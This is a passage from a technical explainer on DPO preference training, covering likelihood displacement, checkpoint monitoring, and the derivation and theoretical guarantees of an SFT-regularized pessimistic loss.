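Scoring a dataset takes one forward pass and no training, so developers can look for troublesome pairs in advance. The raw score tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer than the chosen one, because almost all inner products between hidden embeddings are positive. Razin and colleagues use a length-normalised version when selecting data.

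Pairs can also interfere with one another. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that one gradient step on a single pair made the chosen response more probable, along with another response of similar meaning. One step on a whole dataset made many of the chosen responses less probable. They attribute this partly to semantic correlation, since an update meant for one response also changes the probabilities of similar responses. The single-token experiments show that a single pair can make its own chosen response less probable if its two responses are similar enough, but in ordinary datasets, similarity within pairs and interference between them probably both contribute.

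Displacement remains a problem. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a critical issue for direct methods, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proposes changes to the loss to prevent it.

### When a falling chosen probability is a bad sign

Liu and colleagues attribute the falling log-probability of chosen responses to overoptimisation. In their account, the policy maximises its implicit reward on responses that the data cover poorly. The chosen responses do not have the highest implicit reward, so they lose probability even when people rate them highly. Razin and colleagues are more cautious, calling this displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are substantially worse.

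Some decline is to be expected even in a successful run. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen responses first, so that it roughly imitates them. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the average log-ratio of the chosen responses is then approximately

−KL(π_ref ‖ π)

This is the KL divergence with the two policies swapped. It starts at zero and becomes negative when the policy moves in any direction, including towards better answers. Win rate again rose and then fell when plotted against the square root of this divergence. The chosen responses lost probability throughout, both while the summaries were improving and while they were getting worse.

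A high probability for the chosen responses does not guarantee quality either. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss. The models with the highest chosen log-probabilities were not the most likely to win comparisons against other models. A curve with a peak fitted the relationship between chosen likelihood and win rate with about a quarter less error than a straight line. Higher chosen likelihood was associated with better recall of facts, and slightly lower likelihood with more varied output and better results on new prompts. A reward model judged the comparisons, so the peak's exact location is less certain than its existence.

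The probability of one exact text is also a poor guide to what a policy writes. At a log-probability of −40, the policy would produce the polite answer word for word about once in 2 × 10¹⁷ attempts. Nobody would notice a further fall if other polite answers took its place, but the same fall would be serious if the policy started telling students to ignore their professors.

The benign reading is therefore the better starting point, but it needs checking in each run. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) tracked the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses while training a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Under DPO it fell steadily, so probability must have moved to other responses. Training for 100 epochs on 1% of a dataset exaggerated the effect, and the combined probability does not show how good those other responses were.

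*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found that when training pushes down a response that is already improbable, much of the probability goes to the output that was already most likely. The work calls this side effect squeezing. If squeezing dominates, the outcome depends heavily on whether that output was a good one.

The way to settle the question is to find the responses that gained and judge them:

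1. Sample several responses per prompt from the current policy, using both training prompts and held-out ones.
2. Compute log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) for each sample. A positive value means that the response has become more probable.
3. Have people or a strong judge compare the responses that gained with the chosen response, without knowing which is which.
4. Do the same comparison with samples from the reference policy, to see how often its responses already lost.

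If the responses that gained probability match the chosen ones, the displacement is benign. If they lose comparisons more often than the reference policy's samples did, training has made the model worse. When Razin and colleagues trained models to refuse unsafe requests, for example, the responses that gained probability included harmful answers. Sampling is unnecessary for one-word answers, because the model's full next-token distribution shows which answers gained probability.

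### Why validation loss misleads

Stopping when the loss on held-out data stops improving, the usual advice in supervised training, does not work well for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues found that neither the DPO loss nor accuracy (the share of pairs with a positive margin) was strongly related to their checkpoints' win rates. IPO's accuracy had a weak positive relationship with win rate, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The relationship disappeared among models of the same size.

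The loss misses the same problems on held-out pairs as on training pairs, because it depends only on the margin. The held-out pairs also come from the same source as the training pairs, so if the policy has drifted towards a new kind of answer, no held-out pair will contain it, and the policy may still rank the old kinds correctly.

The average loss can be misleading even as a summary of margins. Raising a margin from 3 to 6 lowers the loss on that pair from 0.05 to 0.002, although the model already ranked the pair correctly. One pair with a margin of −6 adds 6.0 to the total, so a few confidently misranked or mislabelled pairs can make the average rise while most answers improve. Validation loss still helps catch bugs, such as swapped labels, but it is a bad criterion for choosing a checkpoint.

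### What to monitor

The measurements below cover both the dataset and the policy's output. Most DPO training software already logs the first three, but the others require sampling new responses from the current policy to a fixed set of held-out prompts.

| Measurement | How to compute it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen log-probability | Average log π(y_w∣x) over held-out pairs | A steady fall |
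| Rejected log-probability | Average log π(y_l∣x) over the same pairs | A much steeper fall than that of the chosen responses, while those fall too |
| Margin | Implicit reward of chosen minus rejected | Continued growth while judged quality is flat |
| KL divergence | Average log π(y∣x) − log π_ref(y∣x) over fresh samples | Continued growth while judged quality is flat |
| Length | Average number of tokens in fresh samples | Growth beyond the lengths of the chosen responses |
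| Judged quality | Win rate of fresh samples against a fixed set of answers | A fall, or no gain over several checkpoints |

Only the last row measures quality, so it should determine which checkpoint to keep. The other rows help explain a change in quality and show when to look more closely. Logging the chosen and rejected log-probabilities separately is important because, as *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) notes, two policies can improve the same preference objective while redistributing probability very differently.

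The KL estimate must use fresh samples from the policy, because averaging the same log-ratio over the chosen responses in the dataset gives a different quantity, which is often negative.

Shi and colleagues found two further warning signs in the model's ten most likely next tokens. The first is a fall in the entropy of these tokens after an initial rise. The entropy usually rises at first as the chosen responses lose probability, meaning that the model spreads its probability more evenly among the ten tokens. If it then starts to fall, probability is concentrating on tokens other than those in the chosen responses. The second sign is a fall in the total probability of the ten tokens. This makes the output more random, and the model may start switching between languages.

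Judging fresh samples is the most expensive part, and small samples give noisy results. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a 2-point drop between checkpoints could easily be noise. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is about 1.6 points. The judge should see the two answers in random order, as in the Pythia experiments, because language-model judges can favour an answer because of its position.

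Checkpoints should be closest together early in the run, because win rates in the experiments above often peaked in the first 25–40% of the data. Saving one every 5% of the epoch up to the halfway point, and every 10% after that, gives 15 checkpoints. Developers can evaluate a few widely spaced checkpoints first, then those near the best one.

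## Deriving the combined loss from a penalty on reward

Many rewards can fit the same comparisons about equally well. DPO in effect adopts whichever one training reaches, even if it overrates responses that nobody compared. Liu and colleagues instead look for a reward that fits the data without overrating the policy's own responses, which is a form of pessimism. Earlier pessimistic methods for preference data needed either an explicit estimate of the reward's uncertainty or a search over every plausible reward, and neither is practical for a large language model. The derivation below avoids both and ends in a loss that takes one extra line of code.

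### An adversary chooses the reward

Let L(r) be the reward-model loss of the two-stage method, averaged over the dataset. For a given policy π, imagine an adversary who chooses r to minimise

L(r) + η · [average of r(x, y) − average of r(x, y′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

where y comes from the policy and y′ from a baseline policy, π_base. The adversary wants a reward that fits the comparisons but makes the policy look no better than the baseline. The coefficient η sets how much fit the adversary will give up for this. The KL term doesn't involve r, so it affects only the choice of policy.

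The baseline is needed because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Without it, the adversary could subtract an arbitrarily large constant from every reward, making the penalised reward as low as desired without changing L(r).

In the email example, suppose that 73 of 100 labellers preferred the polite answer to the curt one, so the best-fitting reward gap is 1. The baseline always answers politely, the policy always answers curtly, and η is 0.005. Widening the gap lowers the policy's reward relative to the baseline's but worsens the fit, so the adversary widens it only to 1.03. Now suppose the policy always advises ignoring the professor, an answer that appears in no comparison. Lowering that answer's reward doesn't worsen the fit, so the adversary lowers it as far as the set of allowed rewards permits. The penalty therefore falls almost entirely on responses that the data cover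 poorly, although nobody has measured the coverage.

The policy then maximises what the adversary minimises:

max over π, min over r: L(r) + η · [average of r(x, y) − average of r(x, y′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

This is the maximin objective, and its solution is the policy with the highest worst-case value. Nobody could train a language model on it directly, because every change to the policy would require a new search for the worst-case reward function.

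### Swapping the order and solving for the policy

The next step swaps the two searches, so that the reward comes first and the policy responds to it. The result is the minimax objective:

min over r, max over π: the same expression

Swapping the order can change the answer, because moving second is usually an advantage. The answer stays the same here if the set of allowed rewards meets conditions that the next section covers. The KL term gives each reward a single best policy, and Liu and colleagues use this to show that the policy found in the new order also solves the maximin objective.

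With the reward fixed, the policy faces the ordinary RLHF objective, whose exact solution is π_r, with a value of β log Z(x). Putting this value in removes the policy from the problem and leaves a search over rewards alone:

min over r: L(r) + η · average of [β log Z(x) − r(x, y′)]

Z(x) is still a sum over every possible response. DPO's substitution removes it again. Writing the reward of a baseline response in terms of the policy gives

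r(x, y′) = β log(π_r(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x)) + β log Z(x)

and subtracting this from β log Z(x) leaves

β log Z(x) − r(x, y′) = −β log π_r(y′|x) + β log π_ref(y′|x)

The last term is a constant, because training doesn't change the reference policy. The same substitution turns L(r) into the DPO loss. The reward now appears only through its best policy, so developers can search over policies directly, by adjusting the language model's weights:

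combined loss = DPO loss + ηβ · average of −log π(y′|x)

The second term is the SFT loss on responses from the baseline policy. Liu and colleagues call the method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). In their experiments, the baseline responses are the chosen responses. The DPO loss already uses the log-probabilities of these responses, so the extra term adds almost no computation. Earlier methods had also added SFT terms to preference losses, but without a theory of why they should help.

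### Why the penalty turns into imitation

A small calculation helps explain why a penalty on the policy's own reward becomes a term that doesn't use the policy's own responses. The polite answer is a, the curt answer is b and the advice to ignore the professor is c. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, β is 1, and the baseline always gives a. The table compares two rewards under which a scores 1 more than b, so both fit a comparison of a and b equally well.

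| Rewards of a, b and c | Value of the best policy, β log Z | Value minus reward of a | Best policy's probability of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 and 4 | 2.30 | 0.30 | 33% |
| 2, 1 and 0 | 1.54 | −0.46 | 72% |

The first reward is too high for c. The best policy for it gives c often and a rarely, and achieves a high value. The penalty, in the third column, is therefore larger, and it equals −log of the last column divided by 0.45. A policy can score much higher than the baseline under its own reward only if it has moved probability away from the baseline's responses. Penalising the excess reward is the same as penalising that move, because the optimal policy's probabilities and its rewards determine each other.

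Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) derive the same kind of loss in fewer steps in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*. They fit the reward with a penalty on the value of its best policy, and fix the reward's level by requiring it to average zero over the responses of a "calibration policy", which serves as the baseline. Because they start with the reward and not the policy, they don't need to swap the order of optimisation. They also point out that the extra term amounts to a KL penalty, because the average of −log π(y′|x) equals KL(π_base ‖ π) plus a constant. Minimising it therefore pulls the policy towards the baseline.

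This divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in RLHF. It becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any baseline response, whereas probability on a new response matters only because it leaves less for the baseline responses. Cen and colleagues also flip the sign of the term when developers can collect new comparisons during training. The loss then pushes the policy away from the calibration policy so that it explores responses whose reward might be high.

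*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) restricts the adversary to a set of plausible rewards instead of penalising poor fit. Its version for DPO allows any reward whose preference loss is close to the minimum. The resulting loss is DPO plus a multiple of KL(π_ref ‖ π), so the policy imitates the reference policy's responses, good and bad, whereas under RPO it usually imitates the chosen ones. Three similar arguments lead to DPO plus an imitation term, which suggests that the result doesn't depend much on how one sets up the adversary, though one still has to choose what to imitate.

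### The three-response example

Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference probabilities are again 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the dataset holds one comparison, with a preferred to b. They adapted the example from *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), where the reference policy never gives c.

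Since the reference policy gives a and b equal probability, the DPO loss is

log(1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β)

As in the first version of the email example, only π(b) has to reach zero. The SFT term determines how the remaining probability is split between a and c. In the table, the DPO loss for the reference policy is log 2 for any β.

| Policy | π(a) | π(b) | π(c) | DPO loss | SFT loss on a | Average true reward |
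|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.675 |
| One minimum of DPO | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.500 |
| Minimum of the combined loss | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |

The policy in the second row is optimal under the DPO loss but worse than no training. The combined loss selects a for any positive η. In the derivation, giving c zero probability means its implicit reward is infinitely far below that of a, which is where an unrestricted adversary would set it.

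The bad policy gives response *a* slightly more probability than the reference policy does, so a developer who watched only the chosen log-probability would see it rise while the policy got worse.

The example also favours the combined loss, because the chosen response happens to be the best one. If c had a true reward of 2, the policy in the second row would have an expected true reward of 1.5, but the combined loss would still select a, which has a true reward of 1. A pessimistic method gives up good responses that nobody has compared in order to avoid bad ones.

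Fisch and colleagues prove a more general version of the problem. They consider a dataset in which each response appears in only one pair, and a policy with a separate parameter for every response. The minima of the DPO loss are then all the policies that give the rejected responses no probability and the chosen ones any positive probability, however tiny. Changing β affects how quickly training approaches this set of solutions, but not which policies are in it.

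### Whether training would reach the bad policy

A list of minima does not show which one training will find. The three-response example is small enough to check.

Suppose each response has its own adjustable score, or logit, and the probabilities are the exponentials of the logits, rescaled to sum to one. The rescaling factor cancels in the ratio π(b)/π(a), so the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the logits of a and b. A gradient step raises the logit of a, lowers that of b by the same amount and leaves that of c unchanged. The ratio π(c)/π(a) therefore starts at 0.22 and can only fall, so it cannot reach the value of 1 required for the bad policy.

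After the logits of a and b have each moved by 1, the probabilities of a, b and c are 0.82, 0.11 and 0.07. After a move of 2, they are 0.95, 0.02 and 0.03. Plain DPO moves toward the same policy as the combined loss, and the average true reward rises throughout. The same reasoning applies to the setting of Fisch and colleagues, where the degenerate minima exist but gradient descent from the reference policy does not lead to them.

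Razin and colleagues prove a closely related result for language models. If training on one pair of single-token responses changes only the tokens' unembeddings, the probability of the chosen token cannot fall. It did fall in their experiments on real models, because ordinary training also changes the hidden embedding. The three-response example shows an outcome that the DPO loss allows, but the harm occurs only when several responses share parameters.

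Fisch and colleagues analyse a simple model with such sharing. It has one logit per word and ignores word order, so the probability of a response is the product of its words' probabilities. For example, the vocabulary might be "sorry", "busy" and "professor", all equally likely at first, with the model trained to prefer "sorry professor" to "busy professor". "Professor" appears in both responses, so it cancels out of the DPO loss, and training raises the logit of "sorry" and lowers that of "busy".

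| Change in each logit | Probability of "sorry professor" | Probability of "sorry sorry" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.90 |

The chosen response's probability rises at first, then falls as a useless string that no labeller ever saw takes over. Fisch and colleagues show that this model generally moves probability towards strings that repeat whichever word most distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one. The SFT term changes this outcome because it raises the logit of "professor" whenever that word's probability is below one half. The combined loss therefore leads to a policy in which "sorry" and "professor" each have a probability of one half. The chosen response then has a probability of 0.25, the highest this model can give it.

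Xu and colleagues tested for the problem in a small neural network with eight prompts and eight responses. Under DPO, one response that was missing from the comparisons rose in probability from 0.11 to 0.23. Their reward model also overrated some missing responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low. The rise under DPO doesn't prove that shared parameters caused it, because an unseen response can gain probability even when each response has a separate logit. This can happen if the rejected response starts out more probable than the chosen one, although the unseen response never gains by as large a factor as the chosen response. The collapse of the chosen token in the experiments of Razin and colleagues is stronger evidence that shared parameters matter, because separate logits cannot produce it.

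### What the extra term does to the gradient

Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of log π(y_w|x) and log π(y_l|x) with respect to the network's parameters. When the baseline responses are the chosen ones, a training step on one pair moves the parameters in the direction

[ηβ + βσ(−m)] · g_w − βσ(−m) · g_l

A gradient step raises the log-probability of the chosen response with weight ηβ + βσ(−m) and lowers that of the rejected response with weight βσ(−m). Unlike the DPO weight βσ(−m), the SFT weight ηβ doesn't shrink as the margin m grows.

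Liu and colleagues stress that β only changes the size of DPO's gradient, whereas η changes its direction. This is right for a single pair, since plain DPO always moves along g_w − g_l. Over a whole dataset, β also affects the direction, because the margins depend on β and determine how much each pair counts.

The two parts of the upward push are equal when σ(−m) = η, which means

m = log(1/η − 1)

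Liu and colleagues used η = 0.005, which puts the crossover at a margin of about 5.3. With β = 0.1, a pair reaches that margin only once the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have grown by a factor of about 10²³. The two parts would be equal from the first step only if η were 0.5, a hundred times larger. The section on setting up a run covers which weights work in practice.

A small push can still matter if the two DPO pushes nearly cancel. To first order, a step changes the chosen log-probability in proportion to

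[η + σ(−m)] · ‖g_w‖² − σ(−m) · (g_w · g_l)

Razin and colleagues derive the same decomposition, in which the SFT term adds a nonnegative multiple of ‖g_w‖² to the effect of the preference loss. The overlap of a pair is (g_w · g_l)/‖g_w‖². Under plain DPO, the chosen response loses probability when the overlap exceeds 1. With the SFT term, it loses probability only when the overlap exceeds 1 + η/σ(−m). The table gives the values for η = 0.005, with both pushes divided by β.

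| Margin m | Downward push on rejected | Upward push on chosen | Share of upward push from SFT | Overlap above which chosen falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.505 | 1% | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.124 | 4% | 1.04 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.023 | 22% | 1.28 |
| 5.3 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.0053 | 94% | 15.9 |

At the start of training, the SFT term prevents the chosen log-probability from falling only for pairs within 1% of the limit. With so small a weight, the chosen log-probability may still fall early in the run. The term has more effect later, as the DPO gradient fades and the SFT gradient does not. This calculation treats each pair separately. In a real batch, the SFT gradients of many chosen responses may reinforce one another, so the term's effect could be larger than the table shows.

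### Nothing limits how far the rejected response falls

When the baseline responses are the chosen ones, the rejected response appears only in the DPO part of the combined loss. If the chosen response's probability is held fixed, the SFT term is constant, and the remaining loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), has slope βσ(−m) with respect to log π(y_l|x). This slope is positive at every finite margin, so making the rejected response less probable always lowers the loss, however improbable it already is.

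In the earlier example with β = 0.1, the reference log-probabilities were −40 for the polite answer and −30 for the curt one. If the polite answer stays at −40, lowering the curt answer to −130 gives a margin of 10 and a DPO loss of 0.00005. Lowering it to −230 gives a margin of 20 and a loss of 0.000000002. The second policy has the lower combined loss, although in practice neither would produce the curt answer. The gradient shrinks quickly as the margin grows. With separate logits, the margin eventually grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so training keeps lowering the curt answer's probability, but more and more slowly.

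Suppressing an improbable response is also the easiest way to increase the margin. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.001, taking 0.0005 from the rejected response adds 0.69 to the difference in log-probabilities, while giving the same amount to the chosen response adds only 0.005. Cho and colleagues argue that the rejected response can dominate DPO training for this reason. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) makes a similar point about the gradient, in which the change in each response's probability is divided by that probability. Rejected responses that are already rare can keep losing probability throughout training, and responses other than the chosen one may gain it. The SFT term counteracts this only by moving some of the freed probability to the chosen response.

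In a real network, the SFT term can indirectly keep the rejected response's probability from falling as far. If the two responses share many words, g_w · g_l is often positive, so raising the chosen response's probability also raises the rejected one's. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reports an effect of this kind. Its method weakens the downward push once a rejected response has become very improbable, and in one configuration with LLaMA-7B the rejected log-probability then rose by 2.17. The paper attributes this rise to the chosen response's gradient. But the effect depends on how similar the two responses are, so a developer can't rely on it to limit the fall.

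A real limit appears if the imitation term also includes the rejected responses. Fisch and colleagues show this for their version of the loss, in which both responses in a pair come from the reference policy that the term imitates. If each response has an SFT weight of ηβ, the imitation term pushes the rejected response up with strength ηβ, while the DPO term pushes it down with strength βσ(−m). The two balance when σ(−m) = η, at the same margin of 5.3 for η = 0.005. Beyond that margin, making the rejected response less probable increases the loss. Their proof assumes the two probabilities can vary independently, which is only approximately true for a network with shared parameters. The drawback is that the policy also learns to imitate responses that labellers rejected.

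## What the guarantee promises and what it assumes

The guarantee compares the trained policy, which minimises the combined loss, with any policy whose responses the preference data cover well. With high probability, the trained policy's average true reward falls short of the other policy's by at most a constant divided by √N, where N is the number of preference pairs. Quadrupling the number of pairs therefore halves the bound.

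Liu and colleagues prove this for the maximin objective, in which the policy moves before the adversary, and then extend it to the minimax objective that leads to the combined loss. For a comparison policy π, the bound is

shortfall ≤ [(√6/4) · (1 + e^R)² · (C² + 1) · √D + KL(π ‖ π_ref)] / √N

Every reward in the model class lies between 0 and R. The coverage coefficient, C, measures how well the data represent π. D measures the size of the model class. It is the logarithm of the covering number (how many rewards it takes to have one very close to every reward in the class) plus log(1/δ), where δ is the probability that the bound fails. The theorem also fixes the two coefficients:

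β = 1/√N and η = √(24D/N) / (1 + e^R)²

In their appendix, Liu and colleagues leave out the division by (1 + e^R)², but their proof gives the stated bound only with it.

### Covering one policy or all of them

The coverage coefficient C compares two errors of a reward r. The first is its average error on the reward gap between a response from π and a response from the baseline policy. The second is its root-mean-square error on the reward gaps in the dataset's pairs. C is the largest ratio of the first error to the second over all rewards in the class. If C is small, any reward with a small error on the dataset's pairs also has a small average error on the gap between π and the baseline.

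In the email example, suppose the baseline always answers politely, and that 99% of the comparisons pair the polite answer with the curt one, while 1% pair it with the advice to ignore the professor. If each answer's reward can vary freely, C is 1/√0.99, or about 1, for a policy that always answers curtly, and 1/√0.01 = 10 for a policy that always advises ignoring the professor. The factor C² + 1 is about 2 for the first policy and 101 for the second. If no comparisons included the advice to ignore the professor, C would be infinite and the theorem would give no guarantee against a policy that gives that advice.

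The bound against a good policy requires only single-policy coverage, meaning that it depends on how well the data cover that policy and not on how well they cover bad ones. Known guarantees for DPO instead depend on all-policy coverage, the largest coverage coefficient of any policy that the model can represent. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, treat this difference as the test of whether a method is prone to overoptimisation. A pessimistic method needs data only on the answers of one good policy, whereas a method that uses its reward estimates as they are needs data to correct every possible overestimate, including those for answers that no sensible policy would give.

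The two requirements can differ enormously. In one example by Huang and colleagues, the reference policy gives a decent answer half the time and another answer with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of pairs. They define coverage slightly differently, as the average of π/π_ref over the policy's own responses. This coefficient is 2 for a policy that always gives the decent answer and 2n for one that always gives the rare answer. The all-policy coefficient therefore grows as fast as the dataset, so a guarantee that depends on it never becomes useful, however much data is added.

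### How the proof works

The proof first removes the trained policy from the bound. The adversary could have picked the true reward r*, so the trained policy's worst-case score is no higher than its score under r*. The trained policy also has the highest worst-case score of any policy, so its score is at least that of π. Combining these facts gives

shortfall ≤ max over r: [error of r about π + (L(r*) − L(r))/η] + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

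Here the error is the true advantage of π over the baseline minus the advantage estimated using r. Only π appears on the right-hand side, so the data need to cover only π.

The next move bounds the error in rewards by the error in predicted preferences. Let Δ be the root-mean-square error of r about the reward gaps in the data. A reward with a large Δ predicts the labels badly, so it should fit them worse than the true reward does. With probability at least 1 − δ, every reward in the class satisfies

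L(r*) − L(r) ≤ −2κ²Δ² + 3D/N, where κ = 1/(1 + e^R)²

The constant κ is a lower bound on the slope of the sigmoid for reward gaps between −R and R. It is tiny when R is large because the sigmoid flattens out. For example, reward gaps of 4 and 5 correspond to preference rates of 98.2% and 99.3%, which take many labels to tell apart.

What remains is to choose η. By the definition of C, the error of r about π is at most CΔ. The worst case over Δ is then a simple quadratic, which leaves

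shortfall ≤ C²η/(8κ²) + 3D/(ηN) + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term grows with η, because strong pessimism also undervalues π where there is little data. The second shrinks as η grows, because a weak penalty lets the reward overrate the trained policy. The theorem's η makes the two terms equal when C = 1. A developer who knew C could divide η by it, which would replace C² + 1 in the bound with 2C, but C depends on the true reward, which is unknown.

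### The bound in numbers

The table uses 60,000 pairs, C = 1 and an assumed D of 100, and leaves out the KL term.

| Reward range R | (1 + e^R)² | η | SFT weight ηβ | Bound on shortfall | Largest possible shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0.014 | 0.00006 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 2 | 70 | 0.003 | 0.00001 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 22,000 | 0.000009 | 0.00000004 | 1,100 | 5 |

Only the first row beats the trivial bound, and even there, reducing the shortfall to 0.1 would take about 2.9 million pairs. If the polite answer has a reference log-probability of −40, a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of 40 nats, and the KL term adds another 0.16.

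The assumed D is also generously low. Barla and colleagues calculate that if each prompt-response combination has its own free reward, the log covering number is roughly the number of combinations times log N. A value of 100 would then allow about nine combinations. Neural networks share information between responses, but the parameter count of a large one suggests a value in the billions.

The factors of 14 and 22,000 are partly due to a loose constant. The lowest slope of the sigmoid on this range is actually e^R/(1 + e^R)², which would reduce them to 5 and 150. Barla and colleagues note that some exponential dependence on R is conjectured to be unavoidable when no new comparisons arrive during training.

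The SFT weight ηβ shrinks as 1/N, so doubling the dataset halves it. The coefficient η, which sets the SFT term's strength relative to DPO, shrinks only as 1/√N. Liu and colleagues chose their η of 0.005 for two datasets by validation rather than from the formula. One dataset had about 60,000 prompts and the other about 7,000 pairs. With D and R unchanged, the formula would have made η almost three times as large for the smaller dataset.

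The shape of the bound still indicates that good answers need to be well represented in the data, that thorough coverage of bad ones matters less, and that larger datasets call for less pessimism. If π is the reference policy, its KL term is zero, and the bound implies that training shouldn't make the model much worse as long as the data cover its original responses and are plentiful enough. But the bound doesn't help with choosing η for a particular run, deciding how many pairs to buy, or judging a checkpoint. It also doesn't show that DPO would do worse on the same data, because it only limits the shortfall of the method with the supervised loss.

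### The true reward, the optimum and new prompts

The theorem assumes that labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model and that their true reward belongs to the model class. A group of labellers whose majority preferences form a cycle violates the first assumption.

The second part is hard for a language model to satisfy, because the only rewards it can represent are those its policies encode. Some setting of the weights must therefore produce the optimal policy for the true reward. At the theorem's β of 0.004, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds between two responses by e^245, which makes that policy almost deterministic on every prompt. Barla and colleagues also point out how expressive the policy class has to be.

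The limit R is easy to overlook in practice. The combined loss does not keep implicit rewards within a fixed range, and a run whose margins reach 5 is outside the class for R = 1. A developer could set R to 5 to allow for such margins, but the constant would then be 22,000.

The guarantee also applies to the exact solution of the maximin objective, whereas real training stops after a few passes over the data. The proof allows for an inexact solution, but adds the error divided by η to the bound. If the policy's worst-case score is 0.001 below the best possible, the bound rises by 0.001/η, or 0.07 for the first row of the table. Nobody can check this shortfall during training, because computing the worst-case score requires searching over rewards.

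For prompts from a new source, Liu and colleagues multiply the bound by the largest ratio of a prompt's probability in the new source to its probability in training. If legal questions are ten times as common in use as in training, the factor is at least 10. They support the assumption that this ratio is small for their benchmarks by plotting prompt embeddings in two dimensions, where the benchmark prompts overlap with the training prompts. Each embedding has 1,536 dimensions, so overlap in two is weak evidence for the assumption.

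### Swapping the order with a neural network

The maximin theorem makes no assumption about the shape of the reward class, but the combined loss comes from the minimax objective. To show that the maximin and minimax objectives have the same solution, Liu and colleagues assume that the class is compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and that the objective is convex-like. Convex-like means that for any two rewards and any weighted average of their objective values, the class contains a third reward that does at least as well as that average against every policy.

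A class that contains every average of its members meets the second condition. One example is rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, with the weights restricted to a convex set. A class of neural networks may not meet it, because averaging the outputs of two networks usually gives a function that no single network of the same size can compute.

Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail without this condition. In a simple version of their example, there is one prompt and four answers: a safe one, a bad one and two gambles, A and B. The class contains only two rewards, and both are 0.5 for the safe answer and 0 for the bad one. The true reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the other reverses these. With 1,000 pairs, the reference policy gives each gamble a probability of 0.0005. About one dataset in seven then contains neither gamble, so both rewards fit it equally well.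 The table uses the theorem's β of 0.032.

| Policy | Safe answer | Gamble A | Gamble B | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.25 |
| Maximin solution | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| One minimum of the combined loss | 0.01% | 0% | 99.99% | 0.00 |

The maximin policy favours the safe answer because either gamble might be worthless. The minimax objective first selects one of the two rewards, and the best policy for either reward puts almost all its probability on one gamble. The SFT term can't distinguish between the two rewards, because their best policies give the same probabilities to the safe and bad answers, the only ones in the data. If the reward class also contained the average of the two rewards, the combined loss would select it and recover the maximin policy.

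In a larger example with two prompts, Huang and colleagues prove a failure for every β. With probability at least 6%, the shortfall is at least 1/16 whenever β is below 1/(2 log n). For 60,000 pairs, that threshold is 0.045, well above the theorem's β of 0.004. For larger β, they prove a shortfall of at least log 2/(16 log n), which is only about 0.004 for 60,000 pairs, so the example mainly shows a problem with small β.

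A real language model can represent far more than two policies, including cautious ones, so this doesn't show that ordinary runs fail. But it does mean the theorem needs a further argument before it applies to neural networks.

### Whether the data cover the baseline

The coverage coefficient involves the baseline policy as well as π, so the data must cover both. Barla and colleagues object that developers often don't know the distribution that produced their data. The responses in UltraFeedback, for example, come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, whose token probabilities outsiders can't obtain. They argue that if the baseline is the distribution of chosen responses, assuming it is known amounts to assuming the data distribution is known.

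Liu and colleagues could reply with an argument from their appendix. The chosen responses are part of the dataset, so the data cover them as long as both responses in a pair had a fair chance of being preferred. The combined loss also needs only samples from the baseline, not the baseline's probabilities, because the log-probabilities come from the model being trained.

This reply answers the practical half of the objection. If both responses to a prompt are independent draws from one source, the coverage claim is easy to check, because a response's probability of being the chosen one is at most twice its probability under the source. The claim is less secure for the version of UltraFeedback that Barla and colleagues used, where the chosen response is always the one that GPT-4 scored highest out of four. The data must also cover both the baseline and the good policy in the comparison, and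 no developer can verify the latter without knowing what that policy would write.

The theorem's baseline also differs from the one in the code. The theorem uses an exact average over a fixed distribution, such as the distribution of chosen responses that an unlimited supply of labelled pairs would produce. The code averages over the finite sample that also supplies the DPO loss, which can lead to a different policy. In the example with the gambles, the exact distribution would contain gamble A slightly more often than gamble B, because A wins more comparisons. This would break the tie correctly, but it relies on information about the true reward that the dataset lacks.

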